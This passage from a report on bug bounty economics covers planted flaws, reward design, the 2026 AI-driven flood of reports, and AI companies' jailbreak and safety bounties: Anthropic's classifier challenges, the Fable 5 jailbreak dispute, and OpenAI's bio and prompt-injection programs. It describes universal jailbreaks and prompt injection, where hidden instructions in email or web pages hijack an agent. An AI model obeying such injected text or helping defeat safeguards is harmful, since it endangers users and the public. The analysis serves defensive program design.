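In one of the paper's examples, converted into dollars, the prize is $100,000, search costs are spread evenly between $25,000 and $125,000, and each searcher has a 50% chance of success. The chance that someone finds the flaw is 48% if the payer invites 10 people, 74% with 100, and 79% with 1,000. It never passes 80%, because however many people are invited, on average at most about 3.2 of them search. If more did, even the searcher with the lowest costs would expect to lose money. The ceiling disappears if some people search at no cost, for instance because they enjoy it.

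Inviting more people can even make success slightly less likely. In another example from Gersbach and colleagues, where nearly everyone has high costs, inviting four people instead of two lowers the chance of success from 31% to 29%. This problem goes away when a flaw is hard to find, so a payer looking for rare and dangerous capabilities can mostly ignore it.

A payer can learn more about the search by planting a flaw. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest putting a known flaw into the software with its own prize. The chance of winning that prize draws people to the search, where they may also find real flaws. One planted flaw is enough, because the payer gets the most participation for its money by putting all the prize money for planted flaws on the one that is easiest to find. Planting helps most when real flaws are likely, finding them is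 very valuable, and the budget is small.

The paper's numerical example, again in dollars, has two potential finders, whose search costs can be anywhere up to $100,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it. Finding it is worth $200,000 to the payer, who has a prize budget of $50,000. If the whole budget goes to the real flaw, people search when it costs them less than about $12,000, and the payer gains $8,800 on average after prizes. Putting part of the budget on a very easy planted flaw raises the cutoff to about $22,000 and the average gain to $11,100. It also raises the chance that someone finds the real flaw, if it exists, from 12% to 21%. The prizes printed in the paper don't quite satisfy its equations, but prizes of about $34,000 for the real flaw and $16,000 for the planted one do.

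Planted flaws also help measure how hard participants searched. If 40 people sign up and only two report an easy planted flaw, few of them searched seriously, and the lack of other reports is weak evidence of safety. Gersbach and colleagues would also use planted flaws to prioritize reports, since a 2017 study found that fewer than a quarter of submissions on major bounty platforms were valid. The payer could first read reports from people who had found the planted flaw.

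To measure how hard people search for gaps in a model's safeguards, an AI developer could train a test copy of the model to refuse questions about an imaginary chemical, and leave a known gap in its refusals. It shouldn't weaken a real safeguard against weapons to do this. The result would apply only to gaps of that kind.

The payer also has to show that it planted the flaw it claims to have planted. Otherwise a company could dismiss an embarrassing discovery as its own plant and pay the smaller prize. Publishing a hash of the planted flaw before the search begins prevents this. A zero-knowledge proof would also let finders confirm at the start that the flaw was there.

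### Finders who wait

In these crowd models, anyone who finds the flaw reports it and can't withhold it for later or sell it to someone else. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) makes withholding its central problem. It studies smart contracts, small programs that hold money on a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). A thief who finds a serious flaw in a smart contract can often take all the money it holds.

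In this design, several programmers write the same contract independently and the blockchain runs all the versions together. If the versions ever disagree, the contract stops and automatically pays a bounty to whoever triggered the disagreement. A flaw in one version therefore earns a bounty but can't be used for theft, which would require a flaw that affects every version identically.

A dishonest finder with a flaw in one version can claim the bounty now or keep looking for a complete attack, at the risk that somebody else claims first. Claiming pays better if

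bounty > balance / (α × gap + 1).

The balance is the money in the contract, and α is how fast honest finders work compared with the thief. The gap is how many times more likely an attack is to break at least one version than to break all of them in the same way. Breidenbach and colleagues estimated an average gap of 4,400 for three versions from an old NASA experiment. If the thief works as fast as all the honest finders combined, a contract holding $10 million would need a bounty of about $2,300.

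On a blockchain, however, the thief can see an honest claim arriving and pay to have their own claim processed first, so they lose nothing by waiting. Asking people to post a sealed claim before revealing the flaw doesn't help, because the sealed claim alerts the thief, who already knows a flaw and can quickly post a sealed claim too.

The paper proposes disguising each sealed claim as an ordinary payment, which also serves as a deposit. A thief who can't see rivals coming must keep posting new claims just in case. In the paper's example, the bounty is $100,000, the wait is a week and claims expire after 25 minutes. A deposit of $278 is enough to make the theft unprofitable, because the thief would need about 400 claims, at a total cost of roughly $112,000.

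AI bounties can borrow the expiry date: a payer could require finders to reveal a sealed result privately within two weeks or lose their place. Without a deadline, a finder could seal a mediocre result, spend six months improving it, and present the sealed result only if a rival appeared. The automatic detection is harder to borrow, because a difference between two chatbots' answers isn't evidence that either is dangerous.

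### What should the money reward?

Paying only the first person to report a flaw rewards speed, which makes sense when criminals are looking for the same flaw, as in the model that *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) builds on. But this rule also encourages finders to submit before testing a weaker model or a fresh account.

In Gersbach and colleagues' model, a single prize maximizes the chance of discovery, though the added chance can cost more than it is worth. In one example, expressed in dollars, a $100,000 prize gives an 89% chance of a discovery worth $200,000 and leaves the payer $89,000 ahead on average. Splitting the prize into $75,000 for one finder and $25,000 for a second lowers the chance to 84% but leaves the payer $96,000 ahead, partly because the second prize often goes unclaimed. A single prize of about $86,000 would leave the payer equally far ahead, so a payer who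 can change the total gains nothing by splitting it.

Paying for every valid report rewards volume and tempts finders to split one weakness into several reports. Google publishes maximum rewards for its software bounties, but reviewers set each payment based on the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could use the flaw, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). An AI bounty program could use the same discretion to pay extra for good evidence of where a dangerous capability came from.

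A payer can reward effort by paying a fixed fee for each documented search. In the earlier search-or-fake example, honest finders needed a $25,000 reward to break even, but faking became profitable above $14,000 if the payer caught only half the fakes. Suppose the payer covers the $5,000 cost of each search and adds a $5,000 bonus for a discovery. Honest finders no longer lose money when they fail, and the bonus is too small to make faking a discovery profitable. With a 20% success rate, each discovery costs the payer $30,000 on average. People may pretend to search instead, so the payer should vet searchers, read their logs and plant a few flaws to check whether they find them.

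The payer can also hold back part of the reward until slower tests confirm the finding. Suppose the payer splits a $25,000 reward into $10,000 on acceptance and $15,000 after confirmation, and the later tests catch 80% of the fakes that passed the first check. A faker who passes that check would get $13,000 on average instead of $25,000. Holding back money works even on anonymous finders, whom the payer can't fine. But honest finders have to wait. A payer could also save money by never confirming anything, so an independent party should hold the second payment.

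A fee with a modest, partly delayed bonus looks best for capability findings, because they take long searches that often fail. Broken safeguards are easier to check, so payment per valid report suits them better.

### Duplicates and conflicts of interest

If only the first report earns money, a second person who found the same weakness independently gets nothing. Their report is still useful to the payer, because it suggests that attackers could find the weakness too. A small payment for duplicates would encourage people to send them, but it would also encourage friends to share one discovery and report it separately. Dividing a fixed prize equally among reports has a similar problem. A finder with one honest rival gets half the prize, but can get two thirds by submitting again under a friend's name.

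Sealed claims help show which report came first, but someone still has to decide whether two reports describe the same weakness. To earn a duplicate payment, a finder should have to show independent work, such as dated notes and account logs from before the first report. The payer should also check finders' identities privately, even if it lets them stay anonymous in public.

Preventing collusion with insiders requires stricter rules. People who handle the training data, the safeguards, the test questions or incoming reports shouldn't be able to claim rewards, and neither should their relatives or business partners. The ban should continue for some time after they leave, since a former contractor may know about a planted flaw. Finders should declare any such connection when they submit a report, and reviewers shouldn't know who sent it.

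The developer also has a conflict of interest. It saves money and avoids embarrassment if it can blame a danger on the finder's tools or expertise, and the tests that would settle the question usually run on its own systems. For large rewards, an outside examiner should choose the comparison models and run the tests, under rules both sides accepted before the finder handed anything over.

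## Do larger rewards bring more and better reports?

The calculations so far assume that a larger reward persuades more people to search. Software companies have paid for reports of flaws long enough to test this, and the evidence suggests that larger rewards persuade mainly skilled finders. But AI tools have since made reports so easy to produce that several programs have cut their rewards or stopped paying.

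### Google triples its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, after barely changing them since 2013. The maximum went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important products stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, by researchers at Google, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The data cover 957 distinct flaws from 487 finders. For comparison, the study also follows two Google programs whose published rewards stayed roughly the same, one for abuse of its services and one for its open-source software.

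Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, here the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% rise in payments goes with 10% more flaws.

| Flaws reported | Per month, before | Per month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
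| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| "High merit" (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

The total rose by 37%, compared with 11% in the two comparison programs. That increase is modest given that payments nearly tripled, and the researchers couldn't distinguish any sudden jump in July 2024 from chance.

Larger rewards had a much stronger effect on the number of exceptional reports, and the strongest effect on reports of flaws in Google's most sensitive products, with an elasticity of 7.2. That estimate is very uncertain (2.2 to 32) because such flaws are rare. The published percentages imply about 6 in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. Google also redrew the product categories in its reward table in the month of the change, so relabeling might account for some of the increase.

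The severity row is less encouraging, because reports of serious flaws, which the study also counts as high-value, responded to the raise hardly more than reports of flaws in general. A general raise can also be expensive. Multiplying the number of flaws by the average payment gives about $23,000 a month before the change and $116,000 after it. Google spent the extra $93,000 a month to get 5.45 more serious flaws, or about $17,000 each, because it also paid more for the flaws it would have received anyway.

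Both newcomers and veterans contributed to the increase in flaws found. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group were unusually productive, and none of them had moved over from another Google program. Veterans, meaning anyone who had submitted a report before the change, found more of the exceptional flaws and more of those in sensitive products. Part of this was probably because they changed targets, since the share of flaws in ordinary products fell by about half.

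The researchers explain the pattern with two kinds of finder. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties and go where the pay is best. Incidental finders notice a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make reporting it worthwhile. This explanation fits the data, but the study couldn't observe finders' work outside Google. If the productive newcomers had switched from another company's software, the total number of flaws found rose by less than the number found at Google.

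Older research suggests that how a program divides its money into prizes matters, as well as how large the rewards are. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared two browsers over three years. Chrome paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, with a few large prizes and many small ones. Firefox paid about $570,000 for 190, at a flat $3,000 each. The chance of a big prize may have attracted people to Chrome, though the two browsers also differed in other ways. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) found that a finder's chance of discovering another flaw in the same program drops faster than rewards can reasonably rise to compensate. People therefore tend to move to newly opened programs, where easy flaws remain, so a program needs new people if it wants new discoveries.

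### Does buying a flaw make anyone safer?

More reports don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. When a company buys and fixes a flaw, it protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. The benefit of more reports therefore depends heavily on how often two people independently find the same one.

The rate of rediscovery also indicates how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same program and each finds 100 flaws. If 20 are the same, each team found about a fifth of what was there to find, which implies a pool of roughly 500. Buying all 180 distinct flaws would remove more than a third of the pool. If only 5 are the same, the pool is nearer 2,000, and buying all 195 would remove less than a tenth. An attacker who needs just one flaw would hardly notice. (Real pools are probably larger than this method suggests, because both teams tend to find the easy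 flaws.)

Published estimates of how often outsiders find the same flaws differ considerably. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined more than 200 exploits (working attacks built on a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. It found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws after a year, and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. The figure depends heavily on the time span. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts it at under 1% for the first 90 days and 40% over the whole period.

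*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a higher rate. Its first version put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier then acknowledged two mistakes, and the revised paper gives 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

The two studies measured different things. RAND's exploits came from a company that sold them to governments and other customers, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. Such a company has good reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. In a later talk, *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, Ablon also cautioned that the study compared a private collection with public records. If a rival buyer secretly held the same flaw, the records wouldn't show it. So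 5.7% probably underestimates how often someone else finds the same flaw, while the figures from Herr and colleagues suit the widely searched products that most bounties cover.

At RAND's rate, a government that keeps a flaw secret for spying does the public little harm in any one year. Herr drew the opposite conclusion from the higher estimate, telling CyberScoop that governments should keep fewer flaws or more closely examine each decision to keep one.

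AI seems to have made it more common for several people to find the same flaw. Bagnall (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. Tarreau (2026) described daily duplicates on the Linux kernel's security list, where this had never happened before. These are maintainers' impressions rather than measurements, and people running similar tools on the same code will naturally find the same flaws. Attackers can run those tools too, so fixing a flaw that the tools can find is more likely to prevent an attack than it was in 2017. But a reward is less likely to be needed, because somebody else may soon report the flaw for free. Rewards do more good if they go to flaws that common tools miss.

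### Buyers who want the flaw to stay open

Someone who finds a serious flaw can also sell it to an exploit broker, a company that buys working attacks and resells them to governments and others. A broker needs the flaw to stay unfixed, so it also pays the finder to keep quiet. Brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programs, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, but they cover far fewer kinds of flaw. Published price lists may understate what brokers pay or charge. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that its prices were three to five times those on the 2016 list of Zerodium, a well-known broker.

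Some bounties do approach these sums. Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, and SecurityWeek reported that it pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome. Paying this much seems sensible for a few flaws that would let a spy take over millions of phones.

Matching brokers' prices as a general policy would waste money. Suppose ten finders have comparable flaws, and nine would report for $100,000 while the tenth will sell to a broker for $1 million. Unless the company can tell them apart, it has to offer everyone $1 million, and spends an extra $9.1 million to win over one person. The broker or its government customers may then bid higher. To compete for what the broker buys, the company also has to pay for a finished attack, when a description of the flaw might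 have been enough to fix it. Many finders would never sell to a broker, and a bounty can offer them public credit and a clear conscience.

Jailbreaks probably have a smaller market of this kind. A phone exploit gets its buyer into someone else's phone and may work unnoticed for years. A jailbreak usually gets its buyer help from a model, and a downloadable model without safeguards may provide similar help. The developer can also see how people use a jailbreak on the developer's servers and can block it for everyone at once, so jailbreaks are poorly suited to stockpiling.

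There are two likely exceptions. An attack that takes control of another person's AI agent, and with it their email and files, is much like an ordinary exploit, and spies would want it for the same reasons. If only the strongest commercial models could give some kind of dangerous help, a jailbreak for them might also be worth a great deal to a few people who would keep their interest secret. For most jailbreaks, though, a payer can set the reward just high enough to get honest people to search, without outbidding a broker.

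### The flood of 2026

When Google raised its rewards in 2024, a report still took human effort. By 2026, an AI tool could search a program and write up the results for very little money. Tarreau said that the Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct.

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to founder Daniel Stenberg's blog, which carries *The pressure* (2026). For years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted flaws that AI tools had made up, and Stenberg ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. The number of reports fell at first, though curl's move to a different reporting site may also have deterred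 people.

Reports soon picked up again, and their quality improved. By April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, so curl was receiving confirmed flaws at at least six times the 2025 rate while paying for none. Ending the bounty probably did not cause the improvement. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

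Good reports were harder to handle than fake ones, because nobody could responsibly ignore them. In July curl's volunteers and staff took a month off from all vulnerability reports except those from paying customers, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Since October 26 the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people can help with them.

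Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four. The same service had also found one of curl's worst flaws in years. Curl paid no reward for any of these findings, but a maintainer had to spend time checking each one.

Other programs have also stopped taking reports or paying for them. Google's program for flaws in its open-source products, one of the two comparison programs in the 2024 study, stopped accepting reports on October 1, 2026. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It made an exception for some cloud software, directed finders to its other programs, and promised an update in early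 2027. The cloud company Nextcloud suspended its payments, and the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions at the end of March (heise online, *Due to AI*).

Google was still complaining of invalid reports months after Stenberg had declared that problem practically over at curl. One possible reason is that Google still offered money and curl did not, but the comparison is weak because the two may also judge validity differently. Money also can't be the whole cause. Ruby, Node and Rails are open-source projects that paid bounties too, and they saw no meaningful rise in reports during the year when curl was swamped.

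### Fees, reputations and private tiers

The code-hosting site GitHub (2026) tried to keep paying while discouraging careless reports. For reports submitted from July 27, it replaced its reward ranges with fixed amounts and set up a permanent, invitation-only VIP program that pays much more.

| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
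| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every severity level, from a previous $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To qualify for the VIP program, which offers the top rewards, a finder needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

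The Google study gives some support to this design, since a small number of skilled people accounted for much of the improvement there. But GitHub's rules can also give newcomers a reason to report their most dangerous finding last. Suppose a newcomer has found one critical flaw and seven minor ones. Reporting the critical flaw first earns $10,000 for it and $7,000 for the minor ones at VIP rates, a total of $17,000. Reporting the minor flaws first earns $1,750 for them and at least $30,000 for the critical one, a total of at least $31,750. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying the VIP rate for the finding that qualifies someone as a VIP.

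GitHub also requires a minimum reputation score on HackerOne, but lets people who don't have one submit up to four reports while they build a record. Stenberg had wanted a similar threshold for curl in August 2025, but complained on curl's mailing list that HackerOne had no such setting. A limit like GitHub's does little to hinder honest newcomers, but a careless finder may be able to open another account and submit four more reports.

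An entry fee discourages careless reports more directly. If a valid report earns $500 and an AI-written guess has a 1% chance of being valid, the guess is worth $5 on average, which is more than it costs to produce. With a $10 deposit that the finder loses if the report is invalid, the same guess loses $4.90 on average, while a finder with an even chance of being right still makes $245 on average. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments and disputes would create work and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

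Google now prefers short reports that contain a working demonstration of the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. This works well when a computer can run the demonstration, and it makes long, persuasive AI-written explanations useless. But AI tools are also getting good at producing demonstrations.

All these measures work best against bad reports. When most reports are good, as at curl, a payer needs more people to check reports and fix problems, and may do better to spend extra money on them than on larger rewards.

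### What carries over to AI capabilities

A program that pays for reports of dangerous capabilities should expect many bad reports too. Anyone can ask a chatbot for an alarming conversation about viruses and submit the transcript, which a biologist may have to check because a script can't. Suppose each check takes four hours at $150 an hour and one report in twenty is sound, about the rate curl saw in 2025. The payer then spends $12,000 on checking for every sound report, before paying any reward. A refundable deposit would help if finders lost it only for careless or invented reports, and not for honest ones that fell short of the payer's threshold.

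Reputation limits carry over less well. A virologist who has never reported a software flaw has no HackerOne score but may be the person the payer wants to hear from. Professional credentials or a short interview would be a better filter.

It is also uncertain how such people would respond to money. Google's evidence concerns people who already hunted for flaws, many of them for a living. A virologist with a university job, or the user who sent Report C about an agent's imaginary tests, is closer to Google's incidental finder. Incidental finders need fair payment for writing up a discovery but may not search harder if the reward triples. Large prizes seem better suited to jailbreaks, which have a professional community that can change targets.

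The largest difference is that a developer usually can't patch a capability, so buying reports doesn't reduce the number of flaws. If several people independently report the same capability, the later reports suggest that it is easy to find and that the payer should act sooner.

A payer also needs a rule for capabilities that reappear in the next model, perhaps stronger. Paying the full reward each time would let finders collect repeatedly by running an old test on every new model, while paying nothing would give them no financial reason to run it. The payer could avoid both problems by offering a modest fee for each retest and a larger reward only if the capability has grown substantially. The best time to offer this money is probably just after a release, when a new model, like a newly opened bounty program, still has easy discoveries left.

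## What have AI companies paid for, and what did they learn?

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, paying up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws. It asked people to report problems with the models themselves through a separate form, because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. By 2024 Anthropic was running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, and that summer it also offered money for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in July 2025.

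The table compares the main programs. A dash marks something the announcements did not give.

| Program | What earns a reward | Who can enter | Top reward | Secrecy terms | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first classifier bounty (2024) | Universal jailbreak of an unreleased system | Invited testers | $15,000 | – | None found in over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic, public challenge (February 2025) | Answers to all eight test questions | Anyone | $20,000 | Company disclosure policy | One universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid to four teams |
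| Anthropic, second classifier bounty (2025) | Universal jailbreak of an unreleased system | Invited testers | $25,000 | – | – |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 bounty (2026) | – | Outside testers | – | – | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
| OpenAI, biology bounties (July 2025 to April 2026) | Universal jailbreak | Vetted applicants | $25,000 | Confidentiality agreement | – |
| OpenAI, standing biology program (July 2026) | Universal jailbreak | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement | – |
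| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, account abuse | Public | $7,500 | – | – |
| OpenAI, security bounty (as of November 2026) | Ordinary security flaws | Public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | – | 409 flaws rewarded by March 2026 |
| Mozilla's 0din | Jailbreaks and similar flaws in other companies' models | Outside researchers | Depends on severity | Responsible disclosure | 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 |

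### Anthropic's classifier tests

In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered invited testers access to an unreleased safeguard. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it got answers to ten harmful questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, an average of about 16 hours each. None got detailed answers to all ten questions with a single jailbreak.

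The system that passed this test was a prototype that refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, which made it impractical to sell. Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with the lighter classifiers. The results of the 3,000 hours of human testing are therefore evidence about a stricter system than the one Anthropic considered practical.

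Anthropic ran a public jailbreak challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two needed several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first to finish and $20,000 to the first to finish with a universal jailbreak. It later added $25,000 for the other two teams. The prizes may explain why the successes came late, but practice could explain it just as well.

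Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Entrants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated its defenses.

Anthropic (2025) then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of newer classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That program ended on May 18, 2025, and Anthropic moved its participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4 without announcing a result. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological weapons when people found those jailbreaks on social media or other public forums. These reports are promising to collect because the finder doesn't have to build anything.

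Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a redesign prompted by the testing. The new classifier evaluates each answer together with its request. This cut successful attempts by human testers by more than half but required 50% more computing, so Anthropic added a first check that uses little computing, which reduced the total increase to about 1%. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak.

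Anthropic also found that some jailbreaks make a model worse at science, lowering its score on a benchmark of PhD-level questions from 74% to as low as 32%. A finder could therefore win a prize for a jailbreak that makes the model much less capable of helping an attacker. But the loss varied a lot between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects attackers to find some that preserve more of the model's ability.

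### Disputes over Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that pass risky requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic reported that an outside bounty on the model's safeguards against hacking misuse had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside testing organizations had also found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress toward one in a brief first round.

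Shortly afterward, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the method had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, and that the answers contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 may have written them after a classifier was triggered.

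Pliny and Anthropic disagreed partly over terminology. Persuading a model to answer after it has refused is a safeguard failure, and Pliny may well have caused one. Anthropic mainly objected that the answers gave no uplift, which is a separate question. Outsiders could not settle either question from screenshots, because only Anthropic had the logs.

0din, a bounty program run by Mozilla, pays outside researchers for jailbreaks and tests each new model against all the ones it has collected. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0din had finished testing. The trend is encouraging, but the counts probably overstate resistance to new jailbreaks, since developers have had the most time to defend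 against old ones. Hall doesn't say what the 11 jailbreaks got the model to do, which makes them hard to compare with Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks. 0din also sells a scanner that tests models for known weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in showing that weaknesses remain.

The most consequential finding came from outside any bounty, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same, and classes the jailbreaks reported up to then as minor. The US government nevertheless responded to Amazon's report with export controls, and customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks. (Hall blames Pliny's post for this instead.) A bounty that paid only for universal jailbreaks would have paid nothing for what Amazon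 found. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne program for Fable 5 that takes reports of any potential cyber jailbreak.

### What does an empty result show?

Anthropic published both the outcome and how many hours its testers worked, so its null results are easier to judge than most. A rough calculation suggests they are weaker evidence than they look.

In the February 2025 challenge, 3,700 hours of work produced one universal jailbreak. Suppose that finders keep discovering them at that average rate. The chance of finding none in h hours is then

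e^(−h / 3,700).

For h = 1,000 this is 76%, so testers in the Fable 5 bounty would probably have found nothing even if Fable 5 had been no harder to jailbreak than the system that failed sixteen months earlier. The figure is 63% for the 1,700 hours spent on the redesigned classifiers. Testers would need about 11,000 hours to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

One success is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the programs used different models, questions and rules. Other evidence that Fable 5 is well protected is stronger. For example, an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on it with single requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards were tested for thousands of hours in total before launch, including work by governments and private firms. The bounty's 1,000 hours add little to this evidence.

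Hours of testing also differ in value. The UK institute made progress in a short time where the bounty's participants had failed, and skill and access may both have mattered. In earlier work with the US and British institutes, Anthropic let government testers see the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. It also found that sustained collaboration uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did. Criminals can't see those scores, so such testing may overstate how easily they would succeed. A thousand hours from people who each try for a weekend may understate it, because they may miss what a patient team would find in six months.

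The rules can also hide successes. In the February challenge, three of the four teams that got all eight answers did so without a clear universal jailbreak. If the fourth team had not entered, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even though three teams had extracted every protected answer. Someone who wants to make one weapon doesn't need a jailbreak that works on everything. A payer should therefore publish both the number of universal jailbreaks and the number of questions entrants got answered by any method.

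The participant count may also be misleading. Anthropic reports 339 participants, and its chart shows 339 people passing the first question. Either everyone passed or, more likely, the count leaves out people who failed that question. Leaving them out is sensible if they barely tried, but it makes the participants look more skilled than they were as a whole.

Pay affects who searches. The $30,000 that Anthropic promised in February comes to $88 for each of the 339 participants, who worked about 11 hours on average. People who cared only about money would mostly have stayed away, so many participants must have come for the challenge, the publicity or the cause. They were capable enough to win, but their failure in the first five days would have been weak evidence that professionals paid by a government to work on the problem full-time would also fail.

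### OpenAI's three price lists

OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks, for abuse of its products and for ordinary security flaws through separate programs.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical hazards from a fresh chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer in September for the company's next model, but required that the universal jailbreak not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and dropped the $10,000 prize. In July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000.

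Each of these programs vetted applicants and required a confidentiality agreement, which in the first three covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. When OpenAI doubled the reward, it did not say whether anyone had already won. The company may have wanted to attract better finders because nobody had, or it may have thought the results were worth more because several people had. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't treat the prize as evidence of safety.

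Dropping the second prize was probably a mistake. OpenAI can still make smaller payments for partial wins at its discretion, but a finder with five prompts that each get past the safeguards on one question can't count on being paid unless they combine them into one general tool. A guaranteed smaller prize would let people stop before building that tool.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, mainly covers problems with AI agents, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that another person's agent obeys them. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans, but it excludes jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $7,500, for serious, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations for fixing them.

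OpenAI's bounty requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least half the time. Anthropic's security bounty requires only that a report contain enough detail to reproduce the problem. OpenAI's threshold keeps its staff from investigating flukes, but attackers can try as often as they like. A malicious email that hijacks one agent in ten will hijack about 100 if it reaches 1,000. The threshold also gives finders a reason to improve a one-in-ten attack until it qualifies. It would be better to ask for a fixed number of trials and pay according to the measured success rate, since ten successes in 100 trials are enough to show that an attack isn't a fluke.

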